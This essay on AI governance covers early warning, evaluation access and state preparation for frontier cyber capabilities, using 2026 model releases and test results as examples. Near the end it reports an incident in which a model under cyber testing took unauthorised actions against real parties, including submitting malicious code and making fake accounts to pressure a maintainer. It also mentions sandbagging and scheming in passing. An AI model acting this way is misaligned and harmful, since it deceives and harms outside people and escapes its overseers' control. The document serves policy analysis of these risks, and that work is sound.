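# Early warning, evaluation access and advance preparation in the governance of frontier AI

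## Background: how a new AI capability is found, tested and released

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these models and are the first to learn what each new one can do. These capabilities now include finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in well-defended software. Governments, banks, hospitals and the public find out later, some much later.

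Three instruments could narrow this gap. Early warning is information that a capability exists or is near, received in time to act on it. Evaluation access is the permission and practical means to test a model, or to see the methods and results of other people's tests. Advance preparation consists of the defences, plans, staff and legal powers that a state puts in place before a capability is widely available. The three are easy to confuse, but their differences become clearer if we follow one model from training to release and ask at each step who knows what it can do.

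### One model's path: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and published the dates of most of the earlier steps, so the model is a convenient example.

Developers first train a model on a very large body of data, then have it practise tasks and reinforce the behaviour that earns good scores. During this process, not even the developer knows precisely what the model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, reports in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that a standard test may reveal little about a model that has not yet had its later rounds of training.

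In the first days of August, OpenAI's staff tested Astra's coding and cybersecurity skills. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out a "Critical" cyber capability, the level above "High" in its Preparedness Framework, which sets the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. It told the public the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). As far as the public record shows, only OpenAI's staff knew about the possible capability for those first few days. Readers of the notice then learned that the company suspected a serious capability, but they had no way to check.

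Developers also use a new model internally before outsiders get it. OpenAI used Astra as a coding agent, at first under restrictions, with automatic monitors that could alert a human to stop a job. The first users of a new capability are therefore the developer's employees, who learn about it from daily work as well as from tests. OpenAI says in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document of test results that accompanied the release, that this internal experience shaped the safeguards for the public version.

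A few outsiders also tested the model before release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, received versions of Astra, including one without the usual refusals. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under standing agreements with developers. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

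On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the suspicion that Astra met the Critical threshold. The company would first give a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. A foreign government could not have told from this whether any of its power companies were among them.

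Public release followed two days later, 27 days after the first notice. With its ordinary safeguards on, Astra completed 2.4% of OpenAI's test requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that shows a flaw is usable. With the settings OpenAI reserves for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. A ministry that bought a subscription in September and tried the model would therefore have seen almost nothing of the ability it had reason to worry about, and would have had to rely on the developer's document or wait for someone else's results. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on 1 December, though it may have had findings earlier.

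In the last step, a capability spreads from its first developer to other developers, to open-weight models and to attackers. Cheaper versions come first. On 22 September OpenAI added two less expensive models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and rated both High in cybersecurity, so the Critical ability did not reach the cheaper models at once. Open-weight models matter more for security, because anyone can download their parameters, remove the safeguards and run them unobserved. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best of them four to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks, down from the six to ten months the institute had measured through most of 2025. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on short cyber tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February, but on long simulated attacks it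 got only as far as Opus 4.5 from the previous November. One long simulated attack cost about $46 to run with GLM-5.2, against roughly $85 with either Claude model.

If the same gap held for Astra, an open-weight equivalent would appear between January and April 2027. This date range is a simple calculation from the gap, and AISI does not offer it as a forecast. The open models it tested had caught up with closed models from February 2026 and earlier. Two much stronger closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, followed in April, and the institute says its result does not predict whether open models will make a similar jump. However, it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underrated them slightly.

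### Evaluations, scores and thresholds

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including dangerous things. One of the simpler examples in OpenAI's system card is TroubleshootingBench. Scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves, many of them unpublished. For each procedure, they wrote three questions in which someone carries out a step wrongly and the experiment fails. The model has to find and correct the mistake, and its score is the share of the 156 questions it answers correctly.

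OpenAI gave the same test to 12 human experts to provide a comparison. It set its threshold at the 80th-percentile expert's score, which was 36.4%. Astra scored 48.44%.

OpenAI tests models on laboratory troubleshooting because it thinks a lack of hands-on skill is one of the main things preventing novices from making a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum calls this kind of test a bottleneck assessment. A cheaper method is to compare a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe enough to release. The most expensive method is to simulate much of the threat, for instance by having novices attempt a harmless version of the steps with and without the model and measuring how much more often they succeed with it.

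The 36.4% is a mark on one test, whereas a capability threshold is a broader level of ability, set in advance, that triggers a duty or a safeguard when a model crosses it. OpenAI's High threshold in biology and chemistry is a written description, roughly that the model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. The company ran four tests against this threshold, judged Astra to be above the mark on three, and applied the High safeguards as a precaution. It acknowledged that further laboratory studies might change its conclusion.

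The Critical cyber threshold has no pass mark. A model reaches it if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI relied on several benchmarks and on trials in which its experts supervised the model without giving it ideas. In one trial, Astra worked for 29 hours on a widely used browser and produced a working attack. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, and Astra needed 12 more hours to defeat the official version. So even when a developer sets a threshold in advance, deciding whether a model has crossed it can take a good deal of judgement, and in Astra's case OpenAI made that judgement itself.

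### Why a score is a lower bound

A model that solves a task has the ability to solve it, but a failure shows only that the model didn't solve it with the instructions, tools and computing power the tester used. Someone else may get better results from the same model a month later. OpenAI gives this warning about its own results, noting that better prompting, extra training or longer runs could all reveal abilities its testers didn't see.

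Giving a model more computing can greatly increase what it can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from the summer of 2026, reports tests in which the institute gave models larger allowances of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the leading models had an 80% chance of completing cyber tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million, they had the same chance on tasks that take about 14 hours. Models completed one simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert around 20 hours, only when they had at least 30 million tokens. On a set of health questions, however, every model's performance levelled off within its usual allowance. More computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see if it succeeds.

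Refusals also hide ability. Astra scored 63.33% on another of OpenAI's biology tests, below the pass mark of 80%, but it had declined to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. Astra's true ability lies somewhere between the two scores, and a user who found a way around the refusals would have access to it.

A test score can overstate a model's capability if the model has already seen the answers. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test built on known browser flaws, but OpenAI suspects that the result is inflated. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. For an outside government, a low score from a short run is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, while a high score on fresh problems is much stronger evidence that the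 capability is present.

### Who the actors are

Developers own the models, run the first tests and decide on release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, and Chinese developers include DeepSeek.

AI security institutes are government bodies that test advanced models. Britain's AISI is a research organisation inside a ministry, and CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce. They do not license models, and they test unreleased ones by agreement with developers. AISI said in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) that the science of evaluation was still too young for outside tests to certify a model as safe.

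Independent evaluators do similar work from outside government. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra for OpenAI. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39% on Irregular's hard challenges, up from 17% for the previous model. Neither model solved any challenges in the top class. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, a more modest finding than OpenAI's own experts reached with a browser. A second tester is useful because it can reveal such disagreements, but it can examine only what the developer allows.

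Where a statute allows, regulators can demand documents, order changes or impose fines, and they may do so without running tests themselves. One example is the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

Most countries are non-developer states, meaning that no company there builds a frontier model. Some are middle powers with economic or diplomatic weight, and others have hardly any technical staff working on frontier AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, reviewed public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. Most had institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation, and fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The sample is small and not meant to represent the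 world, and public information can miss work that governments don't disclose.

### How government testing began

Before late 2023, developers tested their own models and governments mostly read about the results. In November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and set up what was then the AI Safety Institute (AISI). According to AISI's dated record, it had begun testing models before their release by February 2024. In April it signed a partnership with a new American institute, and in November and December the two published joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU recognised that governments had a role in setting capability thresholds.

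Finding enough time for testing was difficult from the beginning. In its October 2024 account, AISI estimated that a light, automated round of tests took one to two weeks, including checking and writing up the results. The deepest round, in which experts probed the model by hand, could take several weeks. By those estimates, the 27 days between OpenAI's first notice about Astra and its release would have been enough for one thorough round and little else.

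The UK AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later that year.

### How the three instruments come apart

A government can be warned of an AI capability that it cannot test. On 7 August every government could read that Astra might be able to break into hardened systems. A government without an agreement with OpenAI, or without people who knew how to run such a test, had to trust the company's warning or ignore it.

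A state can also test AI models without being prepared for what they can do. An institute may measure a model's abilities very well while the country's hospitals keep running old software, because the people who test models do not repair hospital networks. In its work on open-weight models, AISI tells defenders that they have a short window to act, but the defenders must do the work themselves.

A state can also prepare without any warning. Prompt software updates, tested backups and a rehearsed plan for a large cyberattack are useful whichever model comes next, and none of them requires a developer's permission. Preparation is probably the most accessible of the three for a country with no frontier developer and no testing institute. Such a country can strengthen its defences in general, but it has little basis for deciding which weakness to fix first or how soon it has to finish.

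## The argument that late rules leave most states reacting

A country that doesn't know how soon its defences must be ready has a timing problem. Many people who want earlier notice of AI capabilities believe that most of the world has this problem, and that laws passed after a capability appears can't solve it. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has made a similar complaint, describing governments as playing catch-up. In full, the argument runs:

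1. New capabilities appear first in a few companies in very few countries.
2. They spread faster than legislatures make laws.
3. The harms they cause cross borders.
4. A state that learns of a capability late cannot prepare for it in time.
5. So rules written after a capability appears leave most states reacting to it.

Even if the first three claims are all true, the conclusion could still be false. If a country could prepare for a new kind of cyberattack in a week, it wouldn't matter much that the attack came from abroad or that parliament needed years to pass a law. The argument therefore depends on how long preparation and legislation take, and researchers have now measured some of these times.

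### Where capabilities first appear

The claim about concentration is the easiest to support. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, on what AI means for developing economies, finds that a handful of companies in a few economies control the most advanced models and the chips and data centres behind them. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment analysis, adds that American companies make the most powerful models, and that the United States and China have a large share of the world's computing power, investment and leading researchers.

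Even between these two countries, resources are very unequal. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research institute Epoch AI, reports an estimate that six leading Chinese developers together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) summarises another estimate, that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee.

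Frontier models need a lot of money and computing, so these are evidence, though only indirect, of who will reach a capability first. Chinese developers make the strongest models that anyone can download. A dangerous capability will therefore probably appear first in an American company and become freely available from a Chinese one some months later. A government with good contacts in the United States might hear about the American model but get no notice of the Chinese release, which is what gives attackers the capability.

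### Months to spread, years to legislate

One way to measure spread is to count how many days before an open-weight model's release a closed model first reached the same score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with a general index of AI performance and found that several leading open-weight models were roughly two to six months behind at launch. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best of them in early December 2026, was 64 days behind when its developer published the weights on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 175 days behind.

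A general index may not be a good guide to one dangerous skill, and Epoch AI also scores models on cybersecurity alone. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October, report that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, about where the best closed models had been six or seven months earlier. GPT-5.4 had reached 157 in March and GPT-5.5 162 in April. By October the best closed models were at 171. This lag roughly matches the four to seven months that AISI found in July, although some of Epoch's scores come from only a few tests. Open-weight models may also be less useful in practice than their scores suggest. When Epoch gave several models samples of its own staff's work, the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined tasks.

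All these lags are measured from the day a closed model became public. Its developer knew about it earlier, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores with private models. OpenAI first gave notice of Astra 27 days before its release, so a state that acted on the notice would have had nearly four weeks more than the measured lag.

Capabilities also spread by becoming cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch research from September on the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter. At that rate, it falls about 13-fold in a year. The fall is steepest just after a model first reaches a score, at 66% a quarter, and slows to 32% a quarter two years later. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science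 fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measures something different and finds much smaller price declines. Adjusted for model quality, the prices of AI services fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, increased token use faster than the price per token fell. An attacker who needs only last year's capabilities can use the cheapest model that has them, so Epoch's measure probably fits that attacker better. But none of Epoch's five benchmarks involves hacking, so its 13-fold figure can't be assumed to apply to the price of cyberattacks.

 

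Price may not matter much, since a long simulated attack cost about $46 in AISI's tests, which would deter few attackers. A further 13-fold fall, to under $4, would mainly let them try many more targets. Hardware isn't much of a barrier either. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

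The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement in December 2023, and the law entered into force on 1 August 2024. Duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply a year later. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's commentary on the scientific report of the same name, gave 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers. The schedule from proposal to enforcement was therefore more than five years and three months long. If open-weight models lag closed ones by six months, they could have caught up with a closed model ten times in that period.

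The AI Act is an unusually large law, and most of it does not concern frontier capabilities, so a narrower law could take less time. Governments can also act without new legislation. In June 2026, for example, the US government cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models less than two weeks after the company had widened it. But only the government with authority over the developer could act that quickly.

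### Harms across borders

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, argued in November 2026 that a risk from a model built in one of a couple of places "can travel anywhere" (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). This is true of cyberattacks because countries run the same browsers, operating systems and network equipment. A flaw in one of these products is present almost everywhere, and an attacker can exploit it from another continent.

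Repairing the flaws also takes work from everyone who uses the software. In *Disclosed CVEs*, Emberson (2026) counted about 1,300 serious software flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly figure from before Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The increase followed Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to that model. A hospital in a country outside the project still has to install the resulting fixes, and it has to do so quickly because attackers can study a published fix to work out the flaw.

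Evidence of actual harm is less clear. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 289 reported attacks since 2023 in which the attackers used AI or credible evidence suggests they did. Of these, 177 occurred in 2026, up to 17 November. AI carried out part or all of the attack in 79 of the 2026 cases, compared with 13 of 80 in 2025 and none of 27 in 2024. However, these are counts of published reports, and investigators now look harder for signs of AI than they did in 2024.

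However, Edelman, in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, found no detectable increase between June and September 2026 in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. A household poll in one rich country would miss an attack on a foreign ministry or power company, and September was too early to show the effects of an open-weight model as strong as Astra. It is well established that states without frontier developers are exposed to these capabilities, but the poll is still a reason for caution about how much damage has resulted so far, which is much less clear.

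### How long preparation takes

When someone breaks into a government network, a computer security incident response team investigates, limits the damage and tells other organisations what to look for. Gill, citing the *World Development Report 2026*, said that high-income countries have 500 such teams and low-income countries have six.

The raw count exaggerates the difference somewhat, because there are more high-income countries. The World Bank classes roughly 85 economies as high-income and about 25 as low-income, so there are around six teams for each high-income country and one team for every four low-income countries. The second figure is consistent with an estimate from World Bank experts, reported in Biometric Update's *World Bank experts urge more investment in DPI security resilience*, that only 20% of low-income countries have a fully functional team.

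Building a response team takes years. The World Bank (2025) describes helping the Kyrgyz Republic set up and start running a government team between 2021 and 2024, and helping Ghana establish a national team and a cybersecurity authority between 2014 and 2023. These are the dates of aid projects and don't show how fast a determined government could build a team. Ghana's project also covered much more than a response team. Still, the Kyrgyz project's three years is about five times as long as open-weight models currently take to catch up on cyber tasks.

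A country that already has a team can prepare by finding out which systems are vulnerable, installing fixes, warning companies and rehearsing for an attack. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) lists other steps a government could take if it had notice before a developer trained a model, such as having the police plan for criminal misuse and having schools and job centres get ready for changes in education and employment. Belfield writes that, until shortly before the paper, governments first heard about a powerful new model from the company's public announcement.

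Some late states can't prepare in time, however early the warning. A country with no response team would need years, so even notice on the first day of a model's training would come too late. A country with experienced staff and well-maintained systems might need only a few weeks, and could sometimes manage without any special notice. Early warning makes the most difference to countries between these extremes, which have people who can act but need several months to do it.

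### Counting the exposed days

Two quantities are enough to show how this works. Warning time is the number of days between a state's learning of a capability and attackers' having it. Preparation time is the number of days the state needs to put its defences in place. The state is exposed for the difference:

exposed days = preparation time − warning time, or zero if the result is negative

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer discovers a capability on day 0, attackers have it on day 240, and a state needs 180 days to prepare. A state told on day 30 finishes preparing on day 210, 30 days before attackers have the capability. A state told on day 120 finishes on day 300, so it is exposed for 60 days. A state that learns of the capability only on day 240, when attackers have it, is exposed for the full 180 days.

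Now suppose that better equipment or more staff cuts preparation to 90 days.

| Day the state learns | Warning time | Exposed days with 180 days' preparation | Exposed days with 90 days' preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 210 days | 0 | 0 |
| 120 | 120 days | 60 | 0 |
| 240 | 0 days | 180 | 90 |

If preparation takes 90 days instead of 180, the state told on day 120 is safe, and the one told on day 240 is exposed for half as long. The latest a state can hear and still avoid any exposure moves from day 60 to day 150. For a state that would otherwise be exposed, preparing a day faster shortens the exposure by as much as hearing a day sooner. But faster preparation will probably help with the next capability too, whereas a developer has to give a new warning each time.

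The result depends on how fast the capability spreads. If attackers get it on day 120 instead of day 240, even the state told on day 30 has only 90 days of warning. That is enough if it needs 90 days to prepare, but if it needs 180, it is exposed for 90 days.

Real estimates of the lag can replace the invented spread date. Suppose a state learns of a capability when a closed model comes out and again needs 180 days. If an open-weight model matches the closed one after 64 days, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did on the general index, the state is exposed for 116 days. If matching takes six and a half months, the middle of Epoch's cyber estimate, the state finishes about two weeks early. The cyber estimate is the better one for a cyber capability, but it is uncertain enough that two weeks is a very small margin.

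Winter-Levy and colleagues call the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". A larger premium would give states more warning time against attackers who rely on open-weight models. But it would also leave defenders more dependent on a foreign company and its government for the best tools to find their own weaknesses.

The formula is greatly simplified. It assumes that defence is worthless until preparation is complete, although a hospital that fixes its most exposed machines in the first week may remove much of its risk. It also assumes that all attackers gain the capability on the same day, although a foreign intelligence service might steal a model long before criminals can download an equivalent. Finally, it counts every day on which an attack could succeed as a day of exposure, even if no attack occurs.

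Late rules delay some defences because those defences need legal powers. If a regulator can't order a power company to replace vulnerable equipment until parliament passes a statute, the time in parliament counts as preparation time. For rules that restrict developers, the effects of delay can be irreversible, since no law can recall model weights that people around the world have already downloaded. The argument is strongest in such cases. A state that waits for a capability to appear before giving its regulators any powers, or before considering how to limit a release, may be able to do little except repair the damage.

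### Acting early on poor evidence

Early rules have problems too. *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by David Collingridge, described one that is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, society can still change its course fairly easily, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say how. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive.

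The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, describes a version of this for general-purpose AI, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities advance quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act too soon, or leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive evidence.

The AI Act shows that the worry about legislating early is real. The Commission's April 2021 draft mostly sorted AI systems by intended use, such as screening job applicants or scoring borrowers. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, lawmakers had to work out duties for models with no single intended use. Had they passed the original draft quickly, Europe would have had a law that largely missed the models now causing most concern.

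This is a good objection to writing detailed rules early, but a weaker one to gathering information early. A ministry can ask a developer for its test results before deciding what to forbid, and the results may help it avoid a bad rule later. Waiting without information is also risky because, as Belfield points out, governments surprised by a new model could overreact with badly judged restrictions.

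Compulsory notice is harder to defend in this way, since a law has to specify what triggers the duty. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A rule based only on training computation would miss the ability a model gains from using more computation during a task, although the Act also allows the Commission to designate models on other grounds. False alarms are also a problem, because a response team already dealing with the extra flaws disclosed in 2026 would have to put some of them aside to prepare for a capability that might never reach attackers.

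Much useful law doesn't depend on predicting a capability. A statute against breaking into computers applies whether or not the intruder used an AI model. A duty on power companies to keep their networks secure doesn't need to be amended when a better model comes out. Defence ministries use similar reasoning in capability-based planning, which prepares for kinds of attack without predicting who will attack. The World Bank advises governments to start from voluntary industry standards and to use existing laws against harms such as unsafe AI systems where markets don't protect people well enough.

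Taken broadly, the argument's conclusion is wrong, because a state with good general laws doesn't start from nothing each time. Such laws shorten preparation, perhaps from 180 days to 90 in the invented example. But a power company can't learn from them that this month is more dangerous than last month. They also need people to enforce them, and countries without a response team are unlikely to have many inspectors. The World Bank warns that without enough capacity to enforce them, rules may exist on paper and give little protection.

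### Warnings that nobody acts on

Near the end of the Biden administration, the United States sorted countries into three tiers that determined how many advanced AI chips they could import. India was in the second tier, and the EU's members were split between tiers, which threatened joint European projects. Leicht argues in *The Awareness Gap* that governments with ambitions in AI should have protested or negotiated at the highest level, and that most hardly reacted. The exception was the United Arab Emirates, which had money and energy to offer and, after the Trump administration took office, negotiated a deal that the old rules wouldn't have allowed.

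These governments had official, public information with fairly obvious consequences, and most of them made little use of it. The case shows that governments can receive information and fail to act on it, but it concerns trade in chips, so it doesn't prove that they would also ignore a warning about an attack on their hospitals. Leicht also reports that visits from the heads of AI companies made many European policymakers more sceptical, because they suspected a sales pitch. A developer's warning about its own model could raise the same suspicion.

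Suppose the state warned on day 30 first spends 150 days deciding whether to believe the warning and who should pay. It starts preparing on day 180, finishes on day 360 and is exposed for 120 days, twice as long as the state that is warned on day 120 and starts at once.

A small country can't make an American developer postpone a release, and it may have nothing to trade for access to the model. Winter-Levy and colleagues advise middle powers to look for leverage in the AI supply chain, which they think would be valuable in almost every future they consider, but few low-income countries have such leverage. A country without it can still work on its own defenses. A warning is useful to that country mainly if it contains enough detail to guide that work and if someone at home has the authority and staff to begin.

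### Harms that need no inside knowledge

Much of the harm people suffer from AI involves capabilities that are already public. AI Governance Tracker's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes AI-enabled crime, including scams, blackmail and sexual images made without consent, as an established risk. Anyone can make convincing fakes. Epoch AI found that American adults correctly identified about 71% of images from early versions of the Midjourney image generator as artificial. For image generators that came out in 2025 or later, the figure was 54%, which is close to guessing. Any police force can learn how convincing the fakes are by trying the tools, without an agreement with a developer.

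In most reported cyberattacks involving AI, it assists a human attacker, as it did in 197 of the 289 cases in *AI Hacking Incidents*. For many governments, hiring more fraud investigators would probably do more good this year than joining a testing programme. The argument for early warning is therefore strongest for capabilities that let attackers do something they couldn't do before, such as finding unknown flaws in well-defended software.

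Governments with small budgets don't always have to choose between the two kinds of harm. Ghana's national response team and cybersecurity authority gave the public a place to report cybercrime, which people had used more than 50,000 times, according to the World Bank. Everyday crime was enough to justify building these institutions, and their staff can also respond when an attacker uses a capability that was new a few months before.

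## What counts as an early warning, and how far it can be trusted

Whether news counts as an early warning depends partly on who receives it. OpenAI's August notice about Astra was early enough for a power company that needed three months to replace its exposed equipment, but much too late for a country that still had to build a response team.

Four kinds of signal can serve as a warning. They tend to appear at different stages of a model's life cycle, and the earlier ones are usually less certain.

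| Signal | What someone has observed | Time it might give |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Plans for a large training run, or a trend in test scores | Months or years, but the date may be badly wrong |
| Precursory capability | A lesser ability that the dangerous one requires | Weeks or months |
| Crossed threshold | Something close to the dangerous ability, in tests | Weeks before release, and perhaps months more before attackers have an open-weight equivalent |
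| Incident or near miss | The ability in use outside a test, or nearly so | None for the victim, possibly months for others |

The times are rough estimates from a handful of cases, most of them in 2026.

### Forecasts from computing power and trends

Developers can start assessing a model's risks before they train it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some companies skip the full assessment if a planned model will use less than a set amount of computation, unless it has a specialised ability, such as one learned from biological sequence data. Staff also consider whether a new architecture or training method could improve the model's abilities more than the amount of computation alone would suggest. If they expect a model to be far more capable than existing frontier models, they may work out the possible threats in advance and change the training data. This can happen months before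 release, but only the developer knows its plans, and the amount of computation is a poor guide to which dangerous skills will appear.

Outsiders can extrapolate from test scores instead. AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

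Suppose a planner in November 2025 was worried about AI completing tasks eight times as long as those models could do. That is three doublings, which would take 24 months by the first estimate and about 14 by the second. The difference of roughly ten months is longer than the lag between closed and open-weight models on cyber tasks. The trend also depends on how AISI runs its tests, since AISI found that raising the compute limit changes how fast the frontier appears to move.

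Forecasts like these are too imprecise for deciding when a hospital should postpone other work to install updates. They are more useful for preparations that take years, such as training a response team, because a government has to start those long before anyone can know the month in which the forecast event will happen.

### Lesser abilities that appear first

Another approach is to look for the components of a dangerous capability before a model has all of them. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) defines a precursory capability as a "but for" skill, one without which the model could not take a certain action. The paper's example is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. A network attack is a simpler example. To take over a company's network, an attacker has to survey it, get into one machine, steal passwords or other credentials, and move on to more machines.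 A model that can't steal credentials probably can't do the whole job alone, so it is useful to know when a model first manages that step.

Apollo's "zoning taxonomy" arranges such skills on a gradient from basic abilities to a "red line" of unacceptable risk. Developers would report each precursory capability to AI security institutes, and similar bodies such as the EU's AI Office, as soon as they found it and before releasing the model. These bodies would guard the information more closely the nearer the capability came to the red line. They would also alert each other, as long as the receiving institute could keep the information secure. Companies could use the same gradient to strengthen their own safeguards in small stages. Apollo suggests that the Frontier Model Forum lead the first attempt to get developers to agree on the list of capabilities.

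Testing for a "but for" skill is more useful for ruling out danger than for predicting when it will arise. If the skill is necessary, a model without it can't perform the dangerous action, but finding the skill doesn't show whether that ability is years away or one training run away. Experts can also be wrong about what is necessary. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an attacker might combine two models, one good at ideas and the other at carrying them out, to get past obstacles that would stop either model alone.

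Hacking poses a further problem because its precursors may be skills that every developer is trying to improve. AISI thinks cyberattack skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of general progress in autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If autonomy and programming are the precursors, nearly every new model will set off an alert.

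The Forum's version of this idea is the leading indicator, an early signal that developers watch for during training. They run quick tests on the unfinished model, such as standard benchmarks or perplexity (a measure of how well the model predicts text), and compare the results with those of earlier generations. A score far outside the usual pattern is a reason to start thorough testing immediately. If those tests confirm a worrying ability, the developer can tighten security for the rest of training and add safeguards before its own employees use the model. An unexpectedly low score also deserves attention, since the test may be faulty or the model may be deliberately underperforming. Some developers have begun building live dashboards for these indicators. However, the Forum acknowledges that nobody can yet reliably predict from a benchmark gain what a model will be able to do in the real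 world.

Some developers also give partial credit on hard tasks, to measure progress before a model succeeds. AISI similarly counts the steps a model completes in The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 16 steps on average. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, averaged 22 steps and finished the whole attack in three of its ten attempts. Anyone who treated Opus 4.6's halfway score as a precursor had at most two months' notice, and could not have told from that score whether a model would finish the attack in two months or a year.

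### Crossed thresholds and near misses

When a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer has usually seen something close to the dangerous ability itself. This is better evidence than earlier warnings provide, but it leaves less time to prepare. With Astra, OpenAI gave governments 27 days' notice of a possible Critical capability but only two days' notice of a near-certain one. A government that needed certainty before spending money lost almost all of the 27 days.

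Outside evaluators may also know something well before the public does. METR (2026), a research nonprofit, concluded on 23 September that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. The public could first read this on 9 November, 47 days later, in a summary that Anthropic had been able to review and edit.

Incidents usually provide the most convincing evidence but leave the least time to respond. One of the clearest near misses happened in July 2026, when AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that involved retrieving protected data from a simulated network. The testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and left it connected to the internet, which was their normal practice then. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised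 actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

AISI published a report on 4 August and then built a test for this behaviour. On 28 September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised activity of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models. The near miss had given the testers something specific to look for, but Astra had already been public for 25 days when AISI reported the result.

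An attack on one country can also warn its neighbours. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions reports that, by mid-August, suspected Chinese actors had used autonomous hacking tools against several government organisations in an Asian country. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services to the US government and has a commercial interest in alarming its readers, so other governments should look for the underlying evidence. If the reports are right, the rest of the region had some time to prepare that the victim did not have.

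### From a finder to a defender

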